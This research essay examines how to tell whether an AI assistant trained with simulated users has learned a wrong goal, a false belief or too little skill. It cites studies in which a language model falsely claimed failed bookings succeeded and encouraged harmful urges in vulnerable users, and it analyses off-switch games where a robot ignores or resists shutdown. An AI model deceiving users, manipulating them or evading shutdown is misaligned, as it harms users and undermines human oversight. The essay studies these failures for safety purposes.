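Suppose the best possible score with one simulated customer is 0.1, and the assistant scores 0.05. With another customer, the best possible score is 0.9, and the assistant scores 0.4. The assistant scores lower with the first customer, but its regret, the gap between the best possible score and its own, is ten times as high with the second. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on the mazes with the lowest scores, the agents didn't become capable in any maze.

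High regret may still come from a lack of skill, so the investigator has to check that the goals really conflict in each candidate the search produces. She also has to check that the search hasn't changed what the user wants. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a search for difficult simulated users that keeps the user's intention fixed. The search exposed weaknesses even in leading language models, at least when they could do only a little reasoning. The experiments covered only tasks where a program can determine success from the state of the environment. If another model judged success, the search might find users who mislead that model.

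Both scores are necessary. A low score on the person's goal could be plain incompetence, and a high score on the suspected goal could be an accident, since a mouse on its way to the cheese may pass through the corner. It also helps to put the scores on a common scale. Shah and colleagues do this for an agent that chops trees:

affinity = (agent's score − random score) / (score of an agent that only chops − random score)

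An agent that moves at random gets 0, and one whose only goal is chopping gets 1. Intermediate values are common enough to plan for. In another of their games, an agent trained in short rounds where monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was nearly always worthwhile. In longer rounds, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone but also collected some apples, which earned the points, so its behaviour fell between the intended goal and the fully mistaken one.

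The last control checks whether the assistant performs well with a partner for whom the intended goal and the suspected wrong goal call for the same actions. This partner should be as unfamiliar to the assistant as the one for whom the goals conflict, or the investigator can't tell whether the conflict or the unfamiliarity caused the failure. The investigator can then interpret the possible results as follows.

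| Agreeing partner: score on person's goal | Conflicting partner: score on person's goal | Conflicting partner: score on suspected goal | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | High | A wrong objective, or a fixed false belief with the same effects |
| High | Low | Low | Lack of skill with this partner, or an objective missing from the list |
| Low | Low | Low | Lack of skill, and no evidence about the objective |
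| High | High | Low | The right objective, at least with this partner |

### Whether the assistant could have done otherwise

Shah and colleagues ran this kind of conflict test on an existing agent, which the Cultural General Intelligence Team (2022) had trained to learn from others in real time in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*. In a simulated landscape full of obstacles, the agent gains a point for each coloured sphere it visits in the right order and loses a point for each wrong one. The order changes from game to game, and the agent has to discover it. In training, a scripted expert visits the spheres in the right order but vanishes at random moments, so the agent also has to remember what it saw.

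Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always goes to a wrong sphere next. They ran 100 games with each kind of partner, in worlds with five spheres. The agent followed the anti-expert through the obstacles, kept losing points, and scored far below a random policy. Its observations included its past rewards, so it had evidence throughout that something was wrong.

Much of this fits the first row of the table. With the expert, the agent typically visits the spheres correctly at its first attempt. A score far below random is hard to reach by accident, because standing still or wandering usually earns 0 or 1. Shah and colleagues also give an example of incompetence in the same world. When they turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. Games with the anti-expert score very low under the original reward function, which rules out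 a misspecified reward.

There is also good evidence that the agent copies its partner. The Cultural General Intelligence Team designed every task as a circuit that could be completed equally well in either direction, and had the expert demonstrate one direction at random. The agent consistently took the direction it had seen, even after the expert had left. Researchers who study imitation in animals use the same design. It would also work for testing assistants, because it distinguishes an assistant that uses what its partner does from one that merely performs better when a partner is present.

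But Shah and colleagues' definition also requires the agent to be capable of the intended task. When its partner is misleading, the agent would have to work out the order by trial and error. Shah and colleagues list its capabilities as moving through the environment and imitating another agent, and neither is enough for that. They report no attempt to tune the agent to explore.

The original study contains evidence on both sides. Its authors measured dependence on the expert by

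CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

where E is the expert's score and the three A terms are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, absent throughout, and present for the first half. An independent agent scores about 0, one that only follows about 0.75, and one that follows and then remembers about 1. During the training of the agent that Shah and colleagues used, this number stayed between about 0.75 and 0.85. If the agent never outscored the expert, its solo score was then at most a quarter of the expert's. So it was poor at exactly what the anti-expert test demanded.

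The training procedure helped to keep the agent dependent on the expert by making tasks harder when CT was high and easier when CT was low, so that a partner's help remained useful. In a simple flat world with four spheres and no such adjustment, agents later learned to test possible orders of the spheres for themselves, and their dependence on the expert fell back towards zero. Agents did not reach this stage when the procedure enlarged the worlds as they improved.

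The stage did exist for closely related agents, but only for those that had first learned to follow, which supports Shah and colleagues. Agents that trained without an expert failed to solve even part of the five-sphere task. An agent that already follows well may therefore be much quicker to teach than a new one, as their definition of capability requires. But a random guess at the order is right one time in three with four spheres and one time in twelve with five, so success in the easier four-sphere world doesn't guarantee success in the five-sphere one.

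On balance, the experiment shows that the agent competently pursued the wrong goal, which is enough to meet Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization. It doesn't show that the agent could have found the right order, so Shah and colleagues' stricter definition remains unmet. Giving this agent and a new one the same short period of extra training with unreliable partners, then comparing them, would settle whether the stricter definition applies. Even without exploring, the agent could have done better by standing still instead of following.

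It is also debatable whose goal was the intended one. The agent's designers wanted a system that copies people and built one, so copying became a fault only when Shah and colleagues gave the agent a partner not worth copying.

The capability question is easier to answer for a language model that Shah and colleagues tested. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, a written instruction and ten sample dialogues. In each dialogue, a person asks a computer to evaluate an expression with two unknown variables, and the computer asks for both values before answering. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns well. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" and, after the person told it that 6 was 6, answered 8.

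The instruction told the computer to give the value once it knew all the variables. Shah and colleagues conclude that the model's goal was to ask the user at least one question before answering. This test has better controls than the anti-expert test. Expressions with one or three unknowns were as new to the model as expressions with none, so novelty alone can't explain the error, and the arithmetic was still correct after the pointless question. If the model lacked an ability, it was only the ability to leave out a question. Shah and colleagues don't report trying the obvious quick tuning, adding a sample dialogue with no unknowns, but it very likely would have worked.

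The Gopher example carries over to assistants, even if Gopher was only continuing a transcript in the established format and a rule such as "the first reply is a question" is hardly a goal. The person in the sample dialogues is a kind of simulated human who always leaves something out. An assistant that practised with such users for long enough might well keep asking real people for information they had already given.

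### How often conflicts must occur in training

Conflicts between the right and wrong goals can be used in training as well as in testing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how many are needed in training to prevent a wrong goal. They built three games in 13-by-13 mazes with random walls. In one game the cheese is usually in the top left corner, and in another it is usually on a dish. In the third the mouse spends keys to open chests. Keys are usually scarce, so a mouse that values keys for their own sake behaves much like one that values chests. When there are ten keys and three chests, the mouse that values keys wastes time gathering keys it can't use.

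They varied the share of conflicting mazes in training from 0.001% to 10%, then tested the agents in conflicting mazes. With ordinary training, which draws mazes at random, the mouse learned the wrong goal in the corner game and the key game unless about 10% of the mazes were conflicting. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent this.

The alternative they tested trains on the mazes with the highest regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, mazes with the cheese away from the corner have high regret, so the method keeps replaying them until the mouse learns to look for cheese. In the corner game, every version of this method succeeded when 1% of the mazes were conflicting. The strongest version also made altered copies of the high-regret mazes and calculated the best possible score exactly. It succeeded in all three games at every share they tried, down to one in 100,000.

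Outside such games nobody can calculate the best possible score. When the same version had to rely on the best score the mouse had achieved so far, it did worse than random sampling in the key game. A mouse that hoards keys rarely gets a high score in a conflicting maze by luck, so the estimate of the best possible score was too low and the conflict looked unimportant. An assistant's developers would have the same difficulty, because they rarely know how well the assistant could have served a given customer.

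The diagnosis of a wrong goal depends on two checks. In the corner and dish games, all the agents scored highly in mazes where the true and suspected goals agreed. When the goals conflicted, scores on the suspected goal were high where scores on the true goal were low. The key game has no natural score for the suspected goal, so the researchers counted the keys the mouse was carrying. With three chests, the mouse never needs more than three keys.

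Agents that trained only in conflicting versions of the key game did badly in the agreeing ones. They had never seen a maze with few keys and many chests, and without the first check, an investigator might have wrongly blamed their goal.

These percentages don't estimate how often wrong goals arise by themselves. In the dish game, for example, the researchers encoded the dish six times in the mouse's input and the cheese only once, to produce a clearer failure. In the corner game, they also tested individual agents with the cheese in each of the 122 free squares of one maze. Some agents found it in most squares but failed in others, which is a reason to test the assistant with many conflicting partners instead of one.

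Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum will be within ε of the best possible score under any mixture of mazes. The proof assumes that the policy can see which maze it is in. An assistant can't see what its partner wants or how she expresses it, so the guarantee is weaker. Some regret is unavoidable, because no single policy suits every partner who looks the same at the start. If the worst mixture of partners has a large unavoidable regret, training need not reduce the regret with other partners below that level, and a wrong goal could persist with them.

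Even so, developers can't assume that the common remedy of adding a few unusual characters to a large pool of simulated users rules out a wrong goal. In two of the three games, one conflicting maze in a hundred was too few.

### When assistants exploit simulated users

Researchers often say that assistants "hack" or "exploit" the programs they train with. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026), for instance, warns that simulated users tend to agree with an assistant's mistakes, and an assistant may learn to seek their approval instead of success at the task. Whether this is a wrong objective depends on the reward. An assistant rewarded for approval learned what its developers taught it, but for one rewarded only for success at the task, seeking approval would be a mistaken or useless lesson.

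In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. The reward came from comparing the shop's database with the correct final state, so it did not depend on the customer's approval. They trained one agent with the customer's temperature, which controls how random its wording is, set to 0.1, and another with it set to 1.0. The agent with the more predictable customer earned higher rewards and earned them sooner.

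They then tested both agents on τ²-bench at different points in training. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, the agent that had practised with the predictable customer improved at first, but its score on the shop tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. Its score didn't fall with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. The other agent stayed level or kept improving with GPT-4.1, and eventually overtook the first agent.

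The late decline is strong evidence of partner overfitting. Earlier and later versions of the same agent served the same customer, GPT-4.1, so the difficulty of serving that customer doesn't explain the decline. The higher training reward, which Zeng and colleagues treat as a sign of exploitation, is weaker evidence because a predictable customer may simply be easier to help.

They call the problem "user-simulator hacking" and suggest that the agent learned phrasings that draw hints or favourable replies from the customer. They give no example conversation and didn't score the agent on a specific suspected goal, so the experiment can't show that it learned a wrong objective. Reward misspecification is also unlikely to be the main cause, since flattering the customer doesn't change the database. At step 700, the agent could serve customers simulated by GPT-4.1 reasonably well. Further training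 then either damaged that skill or tied it to one simulated customer's way of talking. Until someone investigates further, this is overfitting with an unknown cause, like the role-play-trained assistant's losses in Suh and colleagues' cross-simulator scores.

The same doubt applies to the study's main result. The finished 32-billion-parameter agent succeeded in 79.5% of τ²-bench tasks, compared with 40.7% for the model it started from. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both measurements and also in training, though at the higher temperature in training. It is not known how much of the 38.8-point gain would remain with another customer.

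Their scoring method would make it easy to run a proper conflict test. It counts the rows in which the final database differs from a target, so an investigator could write two targets for each task, one for what the customer needs and one for what the suspected habit would produce. Suppose the suspected habit is carrying out whatever step the customer proposes. A customer who wants a discounted coat in another size might propose cancelling the order and placing it again, which would lose the discount. In the matching control, the coat is at full price and the proposal does no harm. If the agent ends at the wrong target only when there is a discount to lose, it is following the customer's suggestions even when they conflict with the customer's goal.

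In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, using simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the only reward. In one setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and the users couldn't see the failure. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, and it learned to say that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as drug use or theft. They rated it well when it encouraged the urges, and it learned to do so.

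Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users respond well to harmful encouragement. These users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to pick them out and give them harmful encouragement, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the backgrounds didn't say that the users were gullible.

This has nearly everything a conflict test needs. Approval conflicts with the user's welfare for one group and agrees with it for the other, where the model behaves well. Williams and colleagues also compared its replies to near-identical users who differed only in character. These results are clear evidence that the model pursues approval. But the training rewarded approval, and the original reward function scores the harmful conversations highly. As they point out, a model can only maximise this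 reward by treating the two groups differently. The fault is therefore reward misspecification, which neither better exploration nor more varied users would fix while the ratings stayed the same.

The study used language models instead of real users to rate the assistant, and real people might dislike some of what the simulated users rewarded. If real users rated the trained model poorly, it would have overfitted to its raters in addition to learning from a bad reward. The harmful habits also often spread beyond the settings where the model had learned them. The misspecified reward is enough to explain this if users in the new setting would reward the habit too, but if they would punish it, the model has also misgeneralized. Scoring the new conversations with ratings from that setting's users would distinguish the two cases.

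When the researchers used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the booking training data, the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer users away from booking instead. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the model wanted approval and switched methods to get it, because the filtering took place during training, and the training process produced the switch. A better test would be to block the lie in a model that had already learned it, and see whether the model started steering users away from booking without further training.

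The model's written reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Taken at face value, this would mean the model had a false belief about what helps people. Williams and colleagues think it more likely that training distorted the reasoning to fit whatever earned reward, and they caution that such text may not reflect how the model reaches its answers.

Sometimes nobody knows what behavior was rewarded in the cases that matter. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned to be informative on harmless questions and then done the same on a harmful one, which would be goal misgeneralization. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such advice. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings on questions like this were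 inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right.

A conflict test can also easily miss the users who would reveal the problem. In Williams and colleagues' study, the model learned to target 2% of users. A random sample of 50 users has a 36% chance of including nobody from a group that small, and a sample of 100 has a 13% chance. Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language did not detect the behaviour either, since the model scored the same on them as before training. The investigator has to decide in advance which people would reward the wrong behaviour, and then find them.

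## What behaviour cannot settle, and what internal evidence adds

Suppose a person looks at the screwdriver but says "hammer", and the workshop assistant brings the screwdriver. The assistant may have the wrong goal, or it may have a fixed false belief about what glances mean. Further tests can rule out many explanations, but some predict the same behaviour in every test. To choose between those, an investigator needs an assumption or evidence from inside the assistant.

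### The same behaviour from different goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone never determines what an agent wants. They were writing about AI systems that try to infer people's wishes, but the argument applies to any agent. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function that scores each action in each situation and p is a "planner", a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's reasoning, including its biases and false beliefs. A pair fits a policy π if p(R) = π.

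Suppose the assistant always fetches the tool the person glances at. Two pairs that fit are:

- a reward for fetching that tool, and a planner that picks the highest-scoring action;
- a penalty for fetching that tool, and a planner that picks the lowest-scoring action.

The two pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching the assistant for longer won't separate them. A third pair also fits, with a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that fetches the glanced-at tool whatever the reward. Any reward function can fit any policy, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy.

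The second pair is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help to rule it out. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Running a fitting pair's planner on its reward gives the policy, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. The absurd pairs consist of the policy and a few extra lines, so they are about as short as possible. Reversing both halves of a sensible pair also adds very little length, because it takes little more than two minus signs.

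They also argue that a sensible account of a person is much longer than the absurd ones. For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is a conjecture, and it is weaker for a small trained assistant, which may have fewer quirks to describe. Program length also depends on the programming language, and one could design a language to favour any given pair.

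The problem also arises without a perverse planner. *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* presents a case devised by Xavier O'Rourke, in which Alice is playing the last round of a poker game against Bob. If she bets, she may want to win money and think her hand is better than his, or want to lose money and think it is worse. The workshop assistant's behaviour is ambiguous in the same way, because a change in its goal can cancel out a change in its beliefs.

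*Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) tested models that infer agents' motivations and value systems from records of their actions. The models extracted information about motivations 6.1 times as efficiently as information about value systems, because agents with different values often did the same things.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree when they judge one another's wishes, so they must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they reason. The hope is that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would be sufficient.

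Modest assumptions can rule out some explanations of an assistant's behaviour. Suppose an investigator gives the assistant explicit goals, such as going to the third bench, and it reaches them. If she assumes that it plans the same way when it pursues its own goal, she can rule out the planner that picks the lowest-scoring action. To tell a wrong goal from a fixed false belief, she needs a further assumption, such as that the assistant would have revised any belief after enough contrary outcomes. That assumption is riskier, because an assistant trained with a perfectly regular partner may be almost unable to revise its beliefs about people.

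The result also limits what an assistant can learn about people. If the assistant assumes nothing about how a person's wishes lead to her actions, every policy it could choose has a loss of at least half the maximum under some possible reward function. Training with a simulated human supplies these assumptions, whether or not they are true of real people.

### Predicting what an assistant will do with someone new

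Even if the assistant's goal is known, its past behaviour may not reveal what it will do with a new partner. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer can predict. It assumes that the agent maximises expected reward according to its own model of the world, and that this model is correct about the effects of the agent's actions in the training environment. The observer sees the agent's actions, the circumstances and the rewards, but not the model.

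In the main example, a medical system chooses between two treatments. About 40% of the patients in its training data have a certain blood pressure reading. Among them, the first treatment always works and the second works half the time. Doctors now plan to use the system with patients who also take a drug that gives everyone this reading. The data don't show how well the treatments would work for the other 60% of patients if the drug changed their reading. The system could therefore estimate the first treatment's success rate at anywhere from 40% to 100%, and the second's at anywhere from 20% to 80%. These ranges overlap, so an observer can't rule out either choice.

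In the simplest case, where the agent's action doesn't affect the condition that changes, their Theorem 1 reduces to a short rule. Let q be the share of training cases in which the condition already held, and let a and b be the success rates of the better and worse actions in those cases. An observer can rule out the worse action only if

q × a > q × b + (1 − q), or equivalently q > 1 / (1 + a − b)

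The left side of the first inequality is the lowest success rate the agent could expect from the better action, and the right side is the highest it could expect from the worse one. With the success rates in the medical example, q would have to exceed two thirds.

The same rule applies to assistants. Suppose 30% of simulated users wrote very short messages, and asking them a question always worked while guessing worked half the time. A new phone app then makes everyone write short messages. People who write briefly because of the app may differ from those who did so by habit, and the assistant's beliefs about the app's users never affected what it did in training. An investigator who has watched only the training can't rule out that the assistant will guess with these users.

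Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can make tighter predictions about an agent if she has seen it act in several environments and it has correct beliefs about each. This supports testing assistants with many kinds of partner. But they also prove (Theorem 3) that the observer cannot rule out any action, however much data she has, if the agent learns only that its environment has changed and not how.

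All of this assumes that the agent pursues the reward the observer sees. If it has learned some other goal, and the observer can't assume any link between that goal and the reward, she again can't rule anything out. A partial link helps a little. In the medical example, suppose that when the official measure shows that a patient is healthy, the system's own idea of health agrees at least 90% of the time. The system's preference for the first treatment over the second, on a scale from −1 to 1, can then be no lower than −0.64, compared with −1 if there is no link and −0.4 if the system has learned the correct goal. Since even −0.4 allows the system to prefer the second treatment, an investigator who suspects a wrong goal needs observations from the new setting.

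### A wrong goal from a correct reward

Bellot and colleagues mostly hold the goal fixed and ask which beliefs fit the behaviour. Friedl and colleagues do the reverse. In the proof of their Lemma 1, the agent has correct beliefs and the goal varies. The lemma has three conditions:

- the training method may produce any agent that is optimal for the training objective U in every training condition;
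- some other objective, Ũ, has the same optimal policies as U in every training condition;
- in at least one condition outside training, every optimal policy for Ũ is very bad for U.

The training method may then produce an agent that misgeneralizes its goal.

The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere. In training, its policies are also optimal for U, so it is one of the agents the method "may" produce, meaning only that the developers can't rule it out. In the condition where the two objectives diverge, it does very badly by U. The lemma therefore shows that training performance can't guarantee the right goal, but it doesn't give the probability of getting the wrong one.

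Their two main theorems concern an AI system that answers questions and an evaluator who marks the answers. The system earns a point when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will give the answer the evaluator expects instead of the one it believes. Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make them in some other condition. In that case, "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator thinks" have the same optimal policies throughout training, so by Lemma 1 training may produce a system with either goal.

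In the workshop, the evaluator could be a rater who always goes by the person's glance. If the simulated person sometimes looks at one tool while asking aloud for the other, the rater makes predictable mistakes, a form of reward misspecification, and a capable assistant will learn to follow the glance. Theorem 5.2 covers the case where the simulated person's glances are always right in training.

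An assistance game has a rival objective of this kind even when the reward is computed directly from θ. Let b_sim(θ) be the belief about θ that follows from the history and the person's latest action by Bayes' rule, if she behaves exactly like the simulated human. The rival objective, "do what the simulated human would reward", is then

R̃ = Σ over θ of b_sim(θ) × R(s, aH, aR; θ)

With the simulated human as partner, b_sim is the correct belief, so R̃ is the average of the true reward over everything the assistant can't see. Every assistant policy, even a mediocre one, therefore has the same expected score under both objectives, which is more than the lemma requires. With a real person, R̃ rewards the assistant for giving her what the simulated human would have wanted if it had acted as she did. In the workshop, that means fetching the tool she looks at.

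The rival objective also resembles a human-model error. An assistant that has the right goal but is certain that people behave like the simulated human chooses its next action by the same formula as an assistant with the rival objective. Lemma 1 excludes this explanation by assumption, because the agents that Friedl and colleagues define always know how their environment has changed. An assistant gets no such information when it meets a new person, so it may serve her badly because it doesn't know she differs from its training partner.

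Theorem 5.1 carries over only in part, because it covers a single decision that affects nothing else relevant to the reward. One trip to fetch a tool can fit this description, but a conversation can't, since each question changes what the person says next. An assistant in a long conversation still has an incentive to satisfy a predictable evaluator, but it no longer follows that the assistant knows better than the evaluator. Friedl and colleagues need the restriction to show that a capable system has accurate beliefs. Without that step, an assistant that pleases a mistaken evaluator may share the mistake. Lemma 1 doesn't need this restriction.

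The least realistic condition is that training could produce any capable agent, because real training methods favour some agents over others. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well in training, but the mouse went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. Developers who knew such biases in advance could predict which of two goals training would favour. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour goals that are simpler or that provide reward more often. Following a glance is simpler than working out what someone needs, so the bias towards simplicity would probably favour the wrong goal.

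### Reading an assistant's predictions separately

The impossibility results cover training methods that judge an agent only by its behaviour. They don't cover methods that also use internal evidence, which is easiest to obtain from an assistant whose designers kept its predictions separate from the rest of the system.

AssistanceZero, the method Laidlaw and colleagues used for their Minecraft assistant, does this. They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a network to choose actions directly. PPO could easily build a house when it could see the plan, but with the plan hidden, even the best version built only 7% of the house when helping a simulated human. They suspect it failed because it had to learn to predict the plan and act on it at the same time, from a noisy reward.

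AssistanceZero uses one network with four outputs, or "heads". The goal head gives the probability of each type of block at each place in the finished house. The human-action head predicts the person's next action. The value head estimates how many points the pair will earn from now on, and the policy head suggests actions for the assistant. A search procedure then tries out sequences of moves. It draws the person's moves from the human-action head, scores the results against the goal head's predictions, and uses the value head to estimate the points the pair would earn after the last move it tries.

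The rule that turns a house plan into points is ordinary code, so the network can't learn a wrong version of it. A wrong objective could still come from the value head or the policy head, which are trained from experience.

An investigator could replay recorded sessions with real people and measure the error of each head. The 16 participants in the Minecraft study each had an assigned house, so the right answer for the goal head is known at every step. She would also need the same measurements from sessions with the simulated human, since real people may be harder to predict for any assistant. Each fault should then leave its own pattern of errors:

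| Fault | Goal head | Human-action head | Value and policy heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief about what the person wants | Confident in the wrong plan | May still be accurate | Suit the wrong plan |
| False belief about what she will do next | Accurate | Confident in the wrong moves | Suit a partner who moves differently |
| Wrong objective | Accurate | Accurate | Favour results that the true plan does not reward |
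| Lack of skill | Accurate, or unsure between many plans | Accurate, or unsure between many moves | Erratic, with no consistent aim |

An accurate human-action head doesn't show that the assistant understands the person. Suppose people in the workshop need each tool half the time. They will then glance at each tool half the time, whether they always glance at the tool they need or do so only 40% of the time. An assistant can therefore predict glances as accurately as possible and still misread every one.

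The value head can also mislead, because it predicts the points that both players will earn. An assistant trained with the PPO human model, which finishes houses much faster than people, would overestimate the points a real partner will earn. That error would come from a false belief about the partner's speed, even though it appears in the value head.

A faulty goal head may also have no effect on the assistant's actions. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search and let the policy head act alone, the assistant still built 27% of the house with a simulated human, the same as with the search. Without the search, the assistant doesn't use the goal head's output to choose actions, so an error in that output can't directly cause a bad move.

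To test for a causal link, the investigator can replace the goal head's output with the true plan and let the search choose again. If the assistant now builds the right thing, it had misread the person. If it still fails, the cause could be the objective or the search, which has time for only about 20 simulated attempts per move during play and is influenced by the policy head in which moves it tries. The investigator should repeat the test with a longer search before blaming the objective.

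Laidlaw and colleagues report ratings, survey answers and action counts for the sessions with people, but no errors for the separate heads. They released their code and models, so others could make the comparison without training a new assistant. After participants broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often broke other wrong blocks itself, which suggests that its goal estimate responded to real people.

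They did find a fault in the goal head during training. It tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so they added a penalty for departing too far from its earlier predictions. Without the penalty, the assistant built 18% of the house instead of 25%, although the margins of error overlap. If they had known only that the assistant was building less, they would have had little reason to choose this repair.

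### When the parts of an agent disagree

Researchers who search for the agent's goal assume that it has one. Langosco and colleagues tested this assumption in CoinRun, where their agent ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. The agent had a policy, which chose its actions, and a "critic", which predicted future reward and guided the policy's training.

They first compared the critic's predictions for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. The predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic seemed to have learned to value the wall at the end.

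They then made the wall permeable. The agent passed through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there, although the reward was for the coin and the critic's prediction typically peaked just before the wall. If the policy had led the agent to what the critic scored highest, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. An investigator who had inferred the agent's goal from its critic would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour.

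The mismatch supports only limited conclusions, for two reasons. First, PPO doesn't use the critic to choose actions after training, so the finished agent doesn't have two goals competing to control its behaviour. Second, the critic's output is a prediction of reward, so one could describe this critic as wrongly predicting a reward at the wall, which is a false belief rather than a desire. Evidence from inside the network can therefore leave the same ambiguity between goals and beliefs that behaviour does.

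A mismatch would matter more in AssistanceZero, where the search uses the value head. With a simulated human, the assistant did equally well with and without the search, so there is no sign of a serious conflict between the heads. Comparing the two modes with real people would be a simple way to check for such a conflict.

### Finding a goal when no part is labelled

Most language-model assistants have no goal head, so an investigator has to find where the network represents what the person wants, if it does. A common approach is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from the network's internal activity.

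A probe trained only on workshop sessions with the simulated person can't distinguish the tool the person needs from the one they glance at, so the investigator has to include sessions in which the two differ.

Even a successful probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the assistant uses it, she can edit the internal activity to indicate the hammer instead of the screwdriver, leaving everything else unchanged. If the assistant then fetches the hammer, the information she edited affects its choice.

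Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback during training and testing them on models that researchers have deliberately given hidden knowledge. The existing methods they mention are designed to predict what a language model believes. One of them, by Karvonen and colleagues (2025), trains language models to explain the internal activity of other models.

Even a method that reads only beliefs would help explain the workshop assistant's mistake. If a reliable reading shows that the assistant believed the person needed the hammer when it fetched the screwdriver, a false belief about her needs can't explain the mistake. If the assistant can also fetch a hammer when that is its only task, a wrong objective becomes the most likely explanation.

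## What each diagnosis means for deference and shutdown

The workshop assistant's mistakes do little harm as long as someone can stop it. According to a well-known argument, an assistant that is unsure what people want will let them stop it. The argument depends on the assistant having the right objective, reading people correctly and being able to act on its conclusions, so each fault undermines a different part of the argument.

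### Why an uncertain assistant would let itself be switched off

A system with a fixed goal has a reason to stay on, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether uncertainty about the goal would change this. In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. She knows U and the robot doesn't. The robot moves first and can do one of three things:

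- act at once, bypassing her, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait, after which she either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

The robot and the human receive the same payoff. Suppose the robot estimates that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits and the human always judges correctly, she allows the good actions and stops the bad ones, which yields an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore gains 4 on average by leaving the decision to her, even though it estimates that the action is probably good.

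Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. Free information is worth having before any decision for the same reason.

People make mistakes, though. If she is right with probability q, waiting yields

0.6 × q × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 10 = 10q − 4

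Waiting yields more than the 2 expected from acting only if q is above 0.6, which is also the robot's confidence that the action is good. More generally, if the robot's confidence is p, and p is at least one half, acting yields 20p − 10 and waiting yields 10(p + q − 1), so waiting is better exactly when q is greater than p. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should defer to anyone who is more likely to be right than it is.

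The robot therefore defers less as it learns. If it is 95% sure its action is right, it gets 9 on average by acting and 8.5 by waiting for a person who is right 90% of the time. If its confidence is justified, overriding her serves her interests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

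In their model of human error, people make more mistakes when less is at stake. The probability that she lets the action go ahead is 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β at 4.55, she is right 90% of the time when U is +10 or −10, but only 55% of the time when it is +1 or −1. A robot that is 60% sure of the right choice would therefore consult her in the first case but not in the second. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

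Even a faultless assistant may refuse to shut down if the game changes slightly. The post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* considers a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions. The robot proposes one, and the human tells it to shut down because that action is bad. A robot that maximises the human's total payoff will skip the round and propose the other action in the next one, since it might be good. Giving the human a way to say "wait" fixes this, because she would then order a shutdown only if nothing else were worth trying.

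Questions also take up her time. If each one lowers her payoff by c and she is right 90% of the time, waiting yields 5 − c in the example above, so the robot stops asking once c exceeds 3. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that Garber and colleagues showed that private information can lead a robot to resist shutdown even when its goal is right.

An investigator who sees an assistant ignore an order to stop therefore can't conclude that its training went wrong. Its next action is more informative. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, agents that fail to shut down typically pause or act cautiously, and are unlikely to go ahead with the action the human rejected.

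### The same decision with each fault

If the real person is right about the same action 90% of the time, waiting would bring her 5 on average, compared with 2 for acting at once.

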